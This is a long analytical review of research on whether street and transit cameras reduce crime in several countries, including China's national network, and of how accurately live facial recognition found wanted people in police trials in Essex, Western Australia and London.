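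In Montevideo, police started monitoring street cameras around the clock in 2013, and by the end of 2014 the cameras covered 277 of the city's 10,868 street segments. More than a hundred people worked in the monitoring centre, and a patrol typically arrived about five minutes after a call. *Police‐Monitored Cameras and Crime* (Munyo and Rossi, 2020) found that crime fell by about 20% in monitored areas compared with places outside the city. Compared with other streets in Montevideo, the fall was between 19% and 30%, depending on the streets chosen, according to a summary in the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*. The fall was in theft and robbery, while assault and domestic violence did not change. Police also increased patrols in the same areas, so the result reflects the combined effect of cameras and patrols.

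The findings on displacement in Montevideo changed between versions of the study. Alexandrie, citing a 2016 draft, reported that crime rose enough in the rest of the city to cancel the benefit. In *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime*, Munyo and Rossi (2018) instead reported that theft and robbery also fell by 18% in parts of the city without cameras, which they interpreted as the benefit spreading outwards. In the abstract of the final 2020 version, they report only that they found no evidence of displacement.

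The final version is the one to rely on, but something other than the cameras probably caused the 18% fall. The 2018 figures imply that the police districts with cameras together had about 430 fewer thefts and robberies a month. The monitored streets had only about 330 a month to begin with, so some of the fall must have happened on streets without cameras. Cameras on fewer than 3% of the city's street segments are unlikely to have caused the whole fall. In the same years, the government was raising police pay, hiring officers and buying new equipment, which may have reduced crime more in the capital than in the rest of the country. The comparison between streets within Montevideo is therefore more trustworthy than the one with places outside it.

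The evidence from San Francisco and Taipei is more mixed. A 2008 study by King, Mulligan and Raphael found that property crime fell near San Francisco's cameras but violent crime did not. Alexandrie puts the fall at about 30%, and Priks at about 20%. In Taipei, Lai, Sheu and Lu matched 20 places that got cameras with 20 similar places nearby that didn't, and followed both for 27 months before and after installation. Robbery fell significantly more at the camera sites, but thefts from people, vehicle thefts and burglaries did not. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy notes that crime was already falling across the city and that Taipei already had many cameras, so there may have been little crime left for new ones to prevent.

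These studies found clearer benefits on central streets and in central stations than the 2019 review found in town and city centres. One reason may be that they measured crime closer to the cameras. In Medellín, crime fell by 26% within 60 metres of a camera but by 14% between 60 and 120 metres away. An evaluation that counts a whole town centre as the camera area includes streets that no camera can see, which reduces the average effect.

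### Why did the car-park trial find nothing?

In the 2019 review, crime fell most in car parks, by an average of 37%, and the fall was significant in five of the eight individual evaluations. But in a randomised trial in US commuter car parks, published in 2011, La Vigne and Lowry found no benefit from cameras. A randomised trial should normally count for more than several weaker studies, so this seriously challenges the best result for cameras.

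Alexandrie offers two explanations. One is that nobody in the trial watched the cameras and sent police, whereas operators monitored most of the car parks in earlier studies. The other is that the earlier studies may have overestimated the effect, because owners installed cameras after a bad year for crime or made other improvements at the same time, as in Coventry.

The average fall in crime in car parks has also shrunk as evidence has accumulated, from 51% in the previous edition of the review, published in 2009, to 37%. The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to, because the range around the 37% figure starts at a fall of only 5%, which a single trial could easily miss.

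The other randomised trial in Alexandrie's review had a better result. Hayes and Downs tested cameras in shops and found that thefts of razor blades fell by 73%, although the statistical significance depended on the method of analysis. Cameras may work better in shops because a thief can see one pointing at the shelf, while someone breaking into one car among hundreds may not know whether a camera covers it, or may not care if nobody ever comes. This is only a guess, and a randomised trial comparing watched and unwatched car parks would be a much better test. Until someone runs one, the 37% is best treated as the effect of improving a car park's security in general.

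### Does someone have to be watching?

One of the best-known findings of the 2019 review is that crime fell by 15% where cameras were actively monitored and by a negligible 2% where they were not. The case for AI software that watches every feed depends partly on this gap. The obvious explanation is that operators spot trouble and send officers, who stop the crime or arrest someone, and that other offenders learn from this to take cameras seriously.

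But the monitored schemes also differed from the others in other ways. Gaffney and colleagues point out that none of the British schemes in the review was known to be passive. At least 30 of the 54 monitored schemes were British, and British schemes did much better than average. Twelve of the 14 schemes that combined cameras with several other measures were also British, as were six of the eight in car parks. The averages don't separate the effects of these factors. As a rough check, if every evaluation counted equally and all British schemes did about equally well, monitored schemes outside Britain would have reduced crime by only about 6%, not far from the 2% for passive ones.

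The 34% fall when cameras were combined with several other measures has the same weakness. Oddly, adding one measure to cameras made no difference to the average, while adding several made a large difference. The extra measures may only work in combination, or better lighting, fencing and guards might have reduced crime without the cameras.

A randomised trial in Newark offers better evidence that monitoring helps, at least when the police respond. Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2015) gave some of the city's camera areas extra operators and patrols that worked directly with those operators. Gómez and colleagues report that violent crime and disorder fell significantly in those areas. Since all the areas already had cameras, the trial shows that actively using cameras can achieve more than just having them. It doesn't show whether the operators were necessary, because the patrols might have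 reduced crime without anyone monitoring the cameras.

Evidence from Medellín seems to point the other way. The city more than doubled its cameras without hiring more operators, so each of the twelve operators on a shift had 69 cameras to watch, up from 32. An operator was unlikely to be looking at the right screen when a crime happened, yet crime fell by 19%. Arrests did not clearly change, and there was little time for footage to lead to convictions. Gómez and colleagues concluded that the cameras had mainly deterred offenders, who could see the cameras but not how few people were watching.

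The study's conclusion is plausible, but the arrest figures support it less than they seem to. If crime falls by 19% and arrests stay about the same, there are more arrests per remaining crime, so the risk of being caught may have risen even if the number of arrests did not. The arrest estimate is too imprecise to tell, and it covers all arrests, including those for offences that the study didn't count as crimes.

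Property crime fell in San Francisco even though no one monitored the cameras live. In Stockholm, three officers were on duty in the control room at any time, and they checked the cameras after a passenger called. The transport authority hired no extra staff for the cameras. Priks thinks deterrence, rather than imprisonment, explains the drop in crime there, because crime fell as soon as the cameras were installed and pickpockets often receive only a fine.

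These studies suggest that cameras can deter planned theft with little or no live monitoring, provided that offenders notice them. Reducing violence seems to require more, probably a quick police response. If so, using software to monitor unwatched feeds would add little to the cameras' existing deterrent effect on theft, and it would help against violence only where police can respond. It could still deter offenders who heard and believed that the cameras had become more capable.

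### Do cameras help police solve crimes?

Researchers know much less about whether cameras help police solve crimes than about whether they prevent them. In Newark, police acted at the scene about twice as often when camera operators spotted a crime as when someone phoned it in, though the difference was not statistically significant for violent crime. The comparison favours cameras somewhat, because operators see crimes as they happen, while callers may ring after the offender has gone. The figures also don't measure how many cases the police eventually solved.

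The most encouraging results for investigations come from railways, where Piza reports that footage increased clearance rates. Railways are close to ideal for this because stations have many cameras, passengers must go through a few entrances, and a victim can often say which train they were on. On ordinary streets, Piza found inconsistent results, with any improvement mostly in minor offences.

Cameras have shown weak results in solving serious violent crimes, the cases that matter most to solve. In Chicago, police cameras did not improve the clearance rate for fatal or nonfatal shootings, with or without gunshot detectors in the area. A camera may record a shooting without capturing a face clearly enough to identify, and a witness may still refuse to testify.

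Police and courts can nonetheless find footage useful in individual cases. All 20 criminal judges surveyed in Montevideo said they relied on video from the cameras. Munyo and Rossi cite a newspaper report that 288 prosecutions had used images from the system by January 2016. That is few compared with the roughly 470 crimes reported each month on the monitored streets, and nobody knows how many of the 288 prosecutions would have failed without the footage.

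Cameras may also help detect crime even where they don't prevent it. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *CCTV* (2017) reports that an evaluation on Australia's Gold Coast found that cameras helped detect violent offences but did not reduce any type of crime. The evaluators thought an increase in reporting might explain part of the apparent success.

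## Do nationwide camera networks reduce crime?

Nationwide camera networks probably reduce crime, judging by studies of China and Ecuador. In Ecuador, though, some of the crime near the cameras moved a few streets away. The Chinese result depends on an assumption about camera manufacturers that is hard to check. Chinese officials also bought surveillance equipment to control protest as well as crime.

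Studies of single cities can't show whether a nationwide camera network reduces crime. A national network might work better than a local one, because offenders have fewer unwatched places to go and police can follow a suspect from one town to the next. But each extra camera might also prevent less crime, if the places with the most crime got cameras first.

### What happened to crime in China?

The Los Angeles Times (2018) put the number of public and private cameras in China at 176 million. A government project called Sharp Eyes was then extending the network into the countryside, and one district in Jiangsu province boasted that its cameras would "cover everything, with no blind spots". Counts vary widely depending on what they include. State media put the national video system at more than 20 million cameras in 2017, according to the South China Morning Post's *Surveillance state*.

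The same article describes a comparison of cities around the world in which more cameras "just barely" correlated with less crime. This is weak evidence against cameras because the crime index came from Numbeo, a website that surveys its visitors, and because cities with more crime may buy more cameras, which would hide any benefit.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, tried to avoid the second problem. They studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019, when the country was installing cameras on a huge scale, and found that crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser networks. Crimes that happen in public view fell more.

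Their instrumental variable was the number of camera manufacturers a city already had. A city with more of these firms is likely to install more cameras, perhaps because officials favour local suppliers or because nearby firms can deliver and repair equipment cheaply. The firms were there before the cameras, so later changes in crime can't have attracted them. The researchers could therefore set aside cameras that a city bought because of its crime problem, and test whether crime fell faster where local industry had made a dense network more likely.

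A simplified version with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose cities with camera makers add 20 cameras per 1,000 residents and other cities add 10. Crime falls by 15% in the first group and 10% in the second. Then:

Effect of one more camera per 1,000 residents = (15 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.5 percentage points

This method attributes all of the extra fall in crime to the cameras. If two of the five points came from something else about camera-making cities, the true effect would be 0.3 and the estimate would be too high by two-thirds. The error is larger when the instrument is weak. If the two groups differed by only four cameras instead of ten, and the same two points came from something else, a true effect of 0.3 would produce an estimate of 0.8.

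### Are cities that make cameras different?

Cities with camera manufacturers almost certainly differ from other cities. Dahua, one of the largest manufacturers, has its offices in Hangzhou, also home to the internet company Alibaba. Cities like this are richer and more technologically advanced than most, and the important question is whether those differences would have changed their crime trends even without cameras.

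Mobile payment is a plausible alternative explanation. Between 2014 and 2019, people in Chinese cities largely stopped carrying cash, which made picking pockets less rewarding. If residents of high-tech cities gave up cash sooner, theft in public would have fallen faster there even without the cameras. Adjusting for differences in income and growth would only partly correct for this.

Trade could bias the result in the opposite direction. *The Criminogenic Consequence of Export Slowdown* (Ma, Pan and Xu, 2025) found that crime rose more in Chinese cities where exports slowed more sharply, especially in manufacturing regions with many young people, migrants and school dropouts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found more crime in cities with greater exposure to tariffs in the trade war with the United States. Cities that make cameras are manufacturing cities, so if the slowdown hit them harder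 than other places, it would have raised their crime and made the cameras look less effective than they were. If electronics held up better than other exports, the cameras would instead look more effective than they were.

Policing may differ as well. Campante, Chor and Li (2019) found in *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown* that the areas with the worst export slowdowns had more strikes, and that their governments put more emphasis on stability, including in their public security spending. A factory city might therefore have hired police officers in the same years it bought cameras. It is mildly reassuring that Ma, Pan and Xu found that spending on social stability played only a minor part in the link between exports and crime.

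The best evidence that the cameras themselves reduced crime is that the effect was larger for crimes committed in public view. Street cameras should prevent more street theft than fraud, whereas a stronger economy would not obviously reduce public crimes more than others. But extra patrols and the disappearance of cash would also mainly reduce crime in public.

Comparing whole cities also avoids much of the displacement problem, since a thief who moves to an unwatched street in the same city doesn't change the city's total. Only crime that moves to another city could still make the cameras look more effective than they are.

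### Can anyone trust Chinese crime figures?

Chinese police figures are a poor basis for research. ChinaFile's *The Police’s Strength Is Limited, but the People’s Strength Is Boundless* reports that crime is much higher than official statistics suggest. The article describes volunteers who patrol, settle disputes and deal with minor incidents in place of the police. Their work may keep cases off the local crime register and help officials claim that crime has fallen.

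Court records partly avoid this problem. At the end of 2013 China announced a reform requiring courts to publish their judgments online, and researchers have since used them to measure crime. For their study of exports, Ma, Pan and Xu calculated crime rates for each city from the text of millions of judgments. A local police chief can't easily rewrite a judgment but can still decline to open a case, and the data exclude crimes that don't reach court.

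Like arrest counts, the number of court judgments can rise when cameras help police catch more thieves, which would hide some of the cameras' benefit. But a city can look safer if its court publishes fewer of its judgments.

The choice of instrument gives some protection against under-recorded crime, whatever the source of the figures. If officials everywhere hide a similar share of crime, the comparison between cities is still valid. It would be biased if under-recording grew faster in cities with camera makers. This is possible because leaders who want to promote a local camera industry have an extra reason to report success.

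### Was it the cameras or the facial recognition?

The number of local camera makers can't, as the only instrument, separate the effect of cameras on crime from the effect of the software that analyses their pictures. Firms such as Dahua sell both, so a city with several of these firms nearby is likely to have more of both. To separate the effects, researchers would need another factor that led some cities to buy facial recognition while others with just as many cameras did not.

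Purchasing records suggest that ordinary cameras made up most of the network. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*, which draws on about 76,000 government procurement notices, reports that the most common purchases for covering public places were high-definition networked cameras, usually with a resolution of two to four megapixels. But police can run facial recognition on a central computer using pictures from ordinary cameras, so the type of camera doesn't show how they used it. The fall in crime is best read as the effect of the whole system, not as proof that facial recognition works.

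### What did each prevented crime cost?

Ma and colleagues estimate that China spent about $6,373 for each crime the cameras prevented, which they call highly cost-effective. *Keeping an Eye on the Villain* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the working version of the study, gave a figure of $5,922. Both figures are rough and depend on the estimate of how much crime fell. If the cameras prevented half as many crimes as estimated, the cost per crime prevented would be about $12,700.

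Whether $6,373 is good value also depends on the type of crime, since it is a lot to pay to prevent a phone theft but very little to prevent a murder. The larger effect on publicly visible crime doesn't show which is closer to the typical case, because street crime includes both pickpocketing and stabbings. Estimates from single cities are lower, at about $830 in Montevideo (Munyo and Rossi) and about $2,000 on the Stockholm underground, but they cover different crimes in places with different costs.

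### Ecuador's national system

Ecuador is a useful comparison because it holds competitive elections and its emergency service, ECU911, runs the cameras. The service installed its first camera in January 2012 and had 4,730 by August 2019, covering more than 30% of the country's urban land. Roughly 1,000 of its staff work only on surveillance, so even allowing for shifts, each operator watches far fewer cameras than the 69 per operator in Medellín. Only a few cameras have facial recognition, so the Ecuadorian results are almost entirely about ordinary cameras monitored by people.

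*Police video surveillance and crime* (Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez, 2025) uses the way ECU911 chose its camera sites. Technicians first mapped high-crime areas. A team that included police and telecommunications staff then picked the exact spots, considering whether each had a lamp post or other usable structure, a reliable internet connection, and schools, hospitals or government buildings nearby. The researchers accept that the areas were not chosen at random, but they treat the choice of block within each area as unrelated to crime.

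They divided the land around each camera into 100-metre squares, about the size of a city block, and counted the property crimes reported in each square every month from 2014 to 2019. Crime fell by about 33% in squares that got a camera, compared with squares more than 500 metres from one. The drop was smaller in squares farther from a camera, and crime rose beyond 300 metres, the limit of the cameras' range.

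Together, the cameras' two effects reduced crime by about 12%, close to the 13% average in the 2019 review of smaller schemes. That is 5,800 fewer reported crimes a year, equal to about 7% of all property crime reported in Ecuador. The benefit was concentrated in poor, crowded urban areas, where the researchers think ordinary policing is more difficult and expensive.

The researchers also looked at 2.2 million emergency calls that led to a police response, which are less affected by under-reporting. These calls followed a similar pattern, with the fall concentrated near the cameras, so a change in reporting is less likely to explain the result.

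The displacement is more striking because the studies in Medellín and Montevideo found none. Ecuador's cameras have a longer range than Medellín's, so offenders in Ecuador may have to move several blocks to get out of view. A study that checked only the adjoining blocks would not detect that displacement. Some crime may also have moved into the comparison squares beyond 500 metres, which would make both the 33% and 12% figures too high.

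Site selection may also have biased the results, because the team that chose the sites had discretion and its police officials may have known which corners were about to get worse or better. The long-term results are less reliable than the main ones. Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez report that the effect grew over time and tapered off after eight years, but only the cameras installed in 2012 had been up that long. The crime data start in 2014, so no before-and-after comparison is possible for those cameras.

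### Do people feel safer?

The University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* describes a study that combined 22,000 records of government camera purchases in China with household surveys from 2016 and 2018. Local residents felt safer where governments had invested more in cameras. Migrants from elsewhere in China felt safer only if they also had strong social ties, and ties to neighbours helped more than ties to people further away. Good street lighting strengthened migrants' sense of safety, while extreme heat and heavy rain weakened the effect of the cameras.

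Ma and colleagues also found that people in cities with denser networks felt more secure, were more satisfied with the government and worked longer hours. In the 2024 version, women's hours increased the most, perhaps because they had previously avoided travelling home after dark. But a booming electronics industry could also lengthen working hours, so the result may reflect differences between camera-making cities and others that are unrelated to safety.

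Older research, mostly from Britain and America, was less encouraging. *Environmental interventions to reduce fear of crime* (Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues, 2013), a systematic review, found little evidence that street cameras reduced fear of crime. The schemes studied were generally small, and residents who hadn't noticed a few new cameras had no reason to feel safer. A network as large as China's is hard to miss. Chinese residents may also be more careful about what they say in surveys, especially about the government and in places with many cameras. The difference between the countries could therefore partly reflect what people are willing to say about how safe they feel.

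Feeling safer is a benefit even if crime stays the same, but it doesn't show that people are safer. Feeling safer could also lead to more crime. Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez point out that people who trust a camera may walk alone at night or leave a car unlocked, which gives offenders more opportunities.

### Did officials buy the cameras to fight crime?

Fighting crime was only part of the purpose of China's camera network. According to ChinaFile, a 2015 national policy issued by nine party and government bodies called for video surveillance across the country, both to fight crime and as a tool for "social management" and national security.

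Local government spending fits this wider purpose. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that Chinese localities bought more facial recognition after political unrest. Something else might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used changes in the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest, and the link remained. They also found that the technology reduced protest. Weather that normally favours protest produced less of it in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

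Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reports that Dahua launched software in 2021 that raises an alarm when someone opens a banner. Charles Rollet of IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, said the only reason to track banners automatically was to track protests. It is not known which police forces, if any, use the software.

A large purchase of facial recognition is therefore poor evidence that officials had a crime problem, or that they thought the technology would solve it. Simple before-and-after comparisons are also unreliable, because after a riot a city may buy cameras, bring in extra police and arrest many people, and any of these could change the crime rate. Using camera makers that were already there reduces this problem, because a later riot can't have created them. Some of the problem remains if factory closures caused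 unrest in the same manufacturing cities.

The political purpose also affects what counts as crime. Chinese law makes it an offence to gather a crowd to disturb public order or to "pick quarrels and provoke trouble", and prosecutors use both charges against protesters. These are publicly visible crimes, so unless researchers exclude them, a fall in public crime may include demonstrations that people were too frightened to hold. Researchers would then count those demonstrations as prevented crimes when calculating the cost per crime prevented.

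## How reliably does live facial recognition find wanted people?

Live facial recognition rarely flags the wrong person, but it may miss as many as half of the wanted people who walk past. How many it finds also depends heavily on where police use it. In 2026, police in Western Australia made one arrest for about every 11,000 faces they scanned, while London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and made no arrests.

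### Two error rates and one threshold

A live system can miss someone on the watchlist or raise an alert for someone who isn't on it, so testers measure two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of watchlisted people passing the camera whom the system correctly flags. The false positive identification rate is the share of all other people passing the camera whom it wrongly flags. Both rates are needed to judge accuracy, because a system that never raised an alert would have no false positives but would also find no one.

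The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured how changing the alert threshold affects the balance between false alerts and missed matches in the software that Essex Police use, made by the Israeli company Corsight. The laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, then scaled the false alert rates down to estimate those for smaller, more realistic watchlists.

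| Threshold | Watchlisted people found | False alerts, 18,000 on watchlist | False alerts, 1,800 on watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 passers-by | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | Under 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 in 100,000 |

Essex uses a threshold of 55. Lowering it to 45 would find between four and five more of every 100 watchlisted people who pass, but would produce about seven times as many false alerts.

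The length of the watchlist matters because the software compares each passer-by with every photograph on it. A list ten times as long creates ten times as many chances of an accidental resemblance, while the share of wanted people found barely changes. Essex Police mix up two list lengths on their website, where they put the risk of a false alert at "less than 0.2%", which is one in 500, or fewer than one in 57,000. The percentage fits the laboratory's list of 180,000, and the ratio fits a list of 1,800, close to the usual Essex list of about 2,000.

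The table also makes the false alert rates look much more certain than they are. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory recorded only seven false alerts, all involving the same three people, and the standard error is about three-quarters of the estimated rate.

Thresholds don't carry over from one company's software to another's. In an earlier impact assessment, Essex Police said they would use a threshold of at least 0.6 to treat ethnic groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from a test of NEC's software, which Essex doesn't use, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

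### Why did two tests of the Essex system disagree?

At the same threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of watchlisted people in the laboratory's test but only 50.7% in a street test by the University of Cambridge. False alerts were rare in both tests.

The laboratory ran the Corsight software on saved video from five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The crowds included 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, who walked past the cameras a total of 3,988 times. Staff scanned a badge on each pass, so the laboratory knew how many times the software should have recognised each volunteer.

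The Cambridge researchers tested the system live in February 2025, when 188 paid actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford, Essex. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review of the technology, describes the design as an attempt to replicate a real deployment.

Conditions were probably easier in the laboratory's test. All five days were bright and sunny. The laboratory photographed its volunteers on the same day to the police standard for custody pictures, and told them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Wanted people get no such instructions, and their police photographs may be several years old. The software found 84% of the laboratory's volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus. The gap between the two studies is far larger, so weather and lighting would have to differ much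 more between the studies than between those two days to explain it. The teams may also have tested different versions of the software, since Corsight changed it after seeing the Cambridge results.

The county's data ethics committee advised the force to bring the two teams together to explain the discrepancy, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). Until they do, the range from 51% to 89% is a better guide than either figure alone. The Cambridge test is closer to what police do on an Essex street, but the laboratory's test used more volunteers and several locations.

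A small experiment by the force offers uncertain support for the lower figure. After a deployment in Southend in October 2024 produced five alerts, one of them false, officers ran the footage again at a threshold of 40. The software flagged the same five people and four more, who looked like people on the watchlist, though officers couldn't be sure. If all four were genuine, the live system had found only half of the eight wanted people it could have found. But at the laboratory's rates, a crowd of 39,401 faces and a watchlist of 1,322 people should produce about eight false alerts at that threshold, so some or all of the four may have been lookalikes.

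### Does accuracy vary by ethnicity?

In both tests the software was best at recognising Black men. The Cambridge team found that if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist walked past the cameras, the software would correctly identify about ten more of the Black people, a statistically significant difference. The software also recognised men more often than women.

The software Essex Police used was better at correctly identifying Black people than white people, whereas the usual complaint about facial recognition is that it misidentifies Black people. This can still be unfair. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, explained that a Black offender on the watchlist was more likely to be identified than a white one, Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. One possible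 cause is that Corsight trained the software too heavily on Black faces.

The laboratory found that the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but its test, which compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once, found no significant variation between groups. Comparing only Black and white men gives a gap about three times its standard error. That would normally count as significant, but picking the two most different groups out of six makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance. More Black volunteers also happened to attend on the day with the best recognition rate, which explains part of the difference. The two studies therefore disagree less about Black men than their significance results suggest.

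There is also some evidence that false alerts disproportionately affect Black people, but the six misidentifications in the Cambridge test are too few to settle the matter. Four of the six people misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. A share at least this high would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Wilding and Booth quote the study's statement that the result was "unlikely to be due to chance alone", while Jennings summarises the same study as finding no disparity in incorrect identification.

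The laboratory's results at lower thresholds are more worrying. At 50, the false alert rate with the 180,000-image watchlist was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white volunteers. With 18,000 images on the list, that would mean about one false alert for every 375 Black women who passed, and with 1,800, about one for every 3,700. National police guidance suggests that the rate should be below one in 1,000. The laboratory called the software equitable at 55, but it recorded only seven false alerts at that setting, so it had little chance of detecting a difference between groups.

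Essex Police say their records show no ethnic disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. But those records cover only people the software flagged, so they can't be used to settle Bland's objection. To find out whether the software misses more white people, the force would have to know who walked past unnoticed. The force doesn't usually record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists either, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*.

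### Why did Essex stop, and why did it start again?

Essex Police suspended deployments on 26 August 2025. The public learned of this the following March, when the data protection regulator published an audit. In a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the force then said it had paused them because of the possible bias Cambridge found.

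Jennings gives a second reason: three false alerts in nine days, after only one in the previous year. On its website, the force blames poor-quality photographs for all four. That explanation fits only the first two, in October 2024 and on 18 August, when the system accepted tiny images that it should have rejected. Jennings describes the photograph behind the alert on 23 August as "of reasonable quality". The photograph behind the alert on 26 August was a large side-on picture of a missing child, and the match scored 75, far above the threshold. No false match in the laboratory's test scored above 61, and a threshold high enough to exclude all of those would still have let this one through. The force and its supplier responded by requiring larger faces in both the watchlist photographs and the live video.

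Cambridge recommended a lower threshold, which would let police find more people and might reduce the ethnic gap in recognition, but the laboratory's results suggested that it could create an ethnic gap in false alerts. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against setting the threshold below 50 or above 55. He calculated that lowering it to 51 would raise the share of wanted people found by 1.7 percentage points and the false alert rate by 0.23 points, and thought this might not be worthwhile.

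Taylor's second figure comes from the list of 180,000. With a list of about 2,000 people, the increase would be roughly one false alert per 39,000 passers-by. An average Essex deployment before the pause scanned 34,000 faces, so the lower threshold would have added nearly one false alert per deployment and found one more wanted person about every ten deployments. On these figures, keeping the threshold at 55 was reasonable. Essex resumed deployments at that setting in April 2026.

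### How many alerts are correct?

A very low false positive rate doesn't guarantee that most alerts are correct. That also depends on the base rate, meaning how common watchlisted people are among everyone scanned. If T is the true positive rate, F the false positive rate, W the number of watchlisted people who pass, and N the total number of passers-by, then:

Share of alerts that are correct = (T × W) / (T × W + F × (N − W))

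Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera, and five of them are on a watchlist of 18,000. At the laboratory's false alert rate of 0.017%, the other 9,995 people trigger about 1.7 false alerts. The five trigger about 4.5 true alerts at the laboratory's recognition rate of 89%, or 2.5 at Cambridge's 50.7%. So between 60% and 72% of the alerts are correct. The table shows the same calculation for a shorter watchlist and for a place where wanted people are much rarer.

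| Watchlisted people passing | Length of watchlist | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 | 18,000 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 1.7 | 60% to 72% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 1,800 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 0.2 | 94% to 96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18,000 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 17 | 3% to 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,800 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.8 | 22% to 34% |

The software is equally accurate in the first and third rows, but an officer should probably believe an alert in only one of them. When only one person in 100,000 is on the list, most alerts are false even with the shorter list.

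Before the pause, Essex had about one correct alert for every 7,500 faces. If the software was finding 51% to 89% of the watchlisted people who passed the cameras, roughly 1.5 to 2.6 of every 10,000 faces belonged to someone on the watchlist. The example's figure of five is therefore somewhat too large for an Essex high street, but one in 100,000 is much too small.

### Nine errors out of what?

Western Australia tested live facial recognition between June and October 2026 in 100 deployments at 43 locations. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of which were incorrect. Police made 122 arrests, spoke to 146 registered sex offenders and found ten people whose welfare they wanted to check.

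Western Australia Police put the error rate at 0.00065% by dividing the nine errors by all the scans. Bill Rowlings, head of the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia, accused police of "severely gilding the lily". Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), citing the Guardian's coverage, reports that he wanted to judge the trial by how many of the 122 people arrested are eventually convicted. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) divides the errors by the alerts, which gives a rate of 3.1%.

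The police figure measures the risk to an ordinary passer-by, who had about a 1 in 153,000 chance of a false alert on each scan. The 3.1% matters more to an officer deciding whether to approach someone, and to anyone an officer has just stopped. Rowlings's measure is the least suitable for judging the software, because a court may acquit someone the camera correctly recognised. But convictions would help show whether the arrests were worth making.

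The same dispute is at least seven years old. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that University of Essex researchers had found only eight of 42 matches correct in six of the Met's early trials. The Met, which had commissioned the research, attacked the findings. Recent systems do far better almost everywhere when measured the same way.

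The next table gives both error rates where the figures allow. The Croydon row covers the Met's trial of fixed cameras between October 2025 and March 2026, as summarised in Ground News' *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per scan | False share of alerts | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
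| Essex, before the pause | 2,586,230 | 350 | 4 | 1 in 647,000 | 1.1% | 21,600 |
| Essex, after the pause | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | None recorded | 0% | 6,200 |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% | 11,300 |
| London rail police | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 100% | No arrests |
| Croydon | Over 470,000 | Not known | 1 | 1 in 470,000 | Not known | 2,700 |

By the police's preferred measure, the rail trial was about three times as accurate as Western Australia's, yet its only alert was wrong.

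Police appear to get fewer false alerts in the field than the laboratory's test predicts. At the laboratory's rate, Essex would have had about 50 false alerts before the pause, but it had four. The prediction is uncertain because it is based on only seven false alerts and because the laboratory deliberately used equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces on its watchlist. The Essex count of faces may also include some people more than once, for example if two cameras filmed them.

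Some mistakes may also go unrecorded. Under Essex Police policy, officers can confirm a true alert only by speaking to the person. After the pause, 173 alerts led to 143 such interventions, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which cites a company announcement. The other 30 alerts count as correct without that confirmation. The force's website also lists one "incorrect intervention" at a deployment with no incorrect alerts, perhaps because officers stopped the wrong person in the crowd.

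The lack of false alerts since April doesn't show that the software changes worked. At the earlier rate of four in 2.6 million scans, there was a better than even chance of getting none in 353,000.

Only a test with volunteers can measure how many wanted people the software misses, because in a field trial nobody knows who was missed. The disagreement between Cambridge and the laboratory therefore matters more than another year of arrest figures would.

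### Why do some trials find so many more people?

The rail police's result was too poor to put down to bad luck. If alerts had been as common as in Essex before the pause, 500,000 scans would have produced almost 70 alerts, or more than 100 at the Western Australian rate. The force spent £320,000 on equipment hire and police time for 18 deployments over six months, according to the Guardian's report, relayed in Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026).

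Even if the software had only a 50% chance of recognising each wanted person who passed, five such people would have given it a 97% chance of at least one correct alert. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist went through the stations while the cameras were on, or the system performed much worse there than in either test. The published totals are consistent with both explanations. The cameras may also have scanned the same commuters repeatedly, and so seen far fewer than 500,000 different people.

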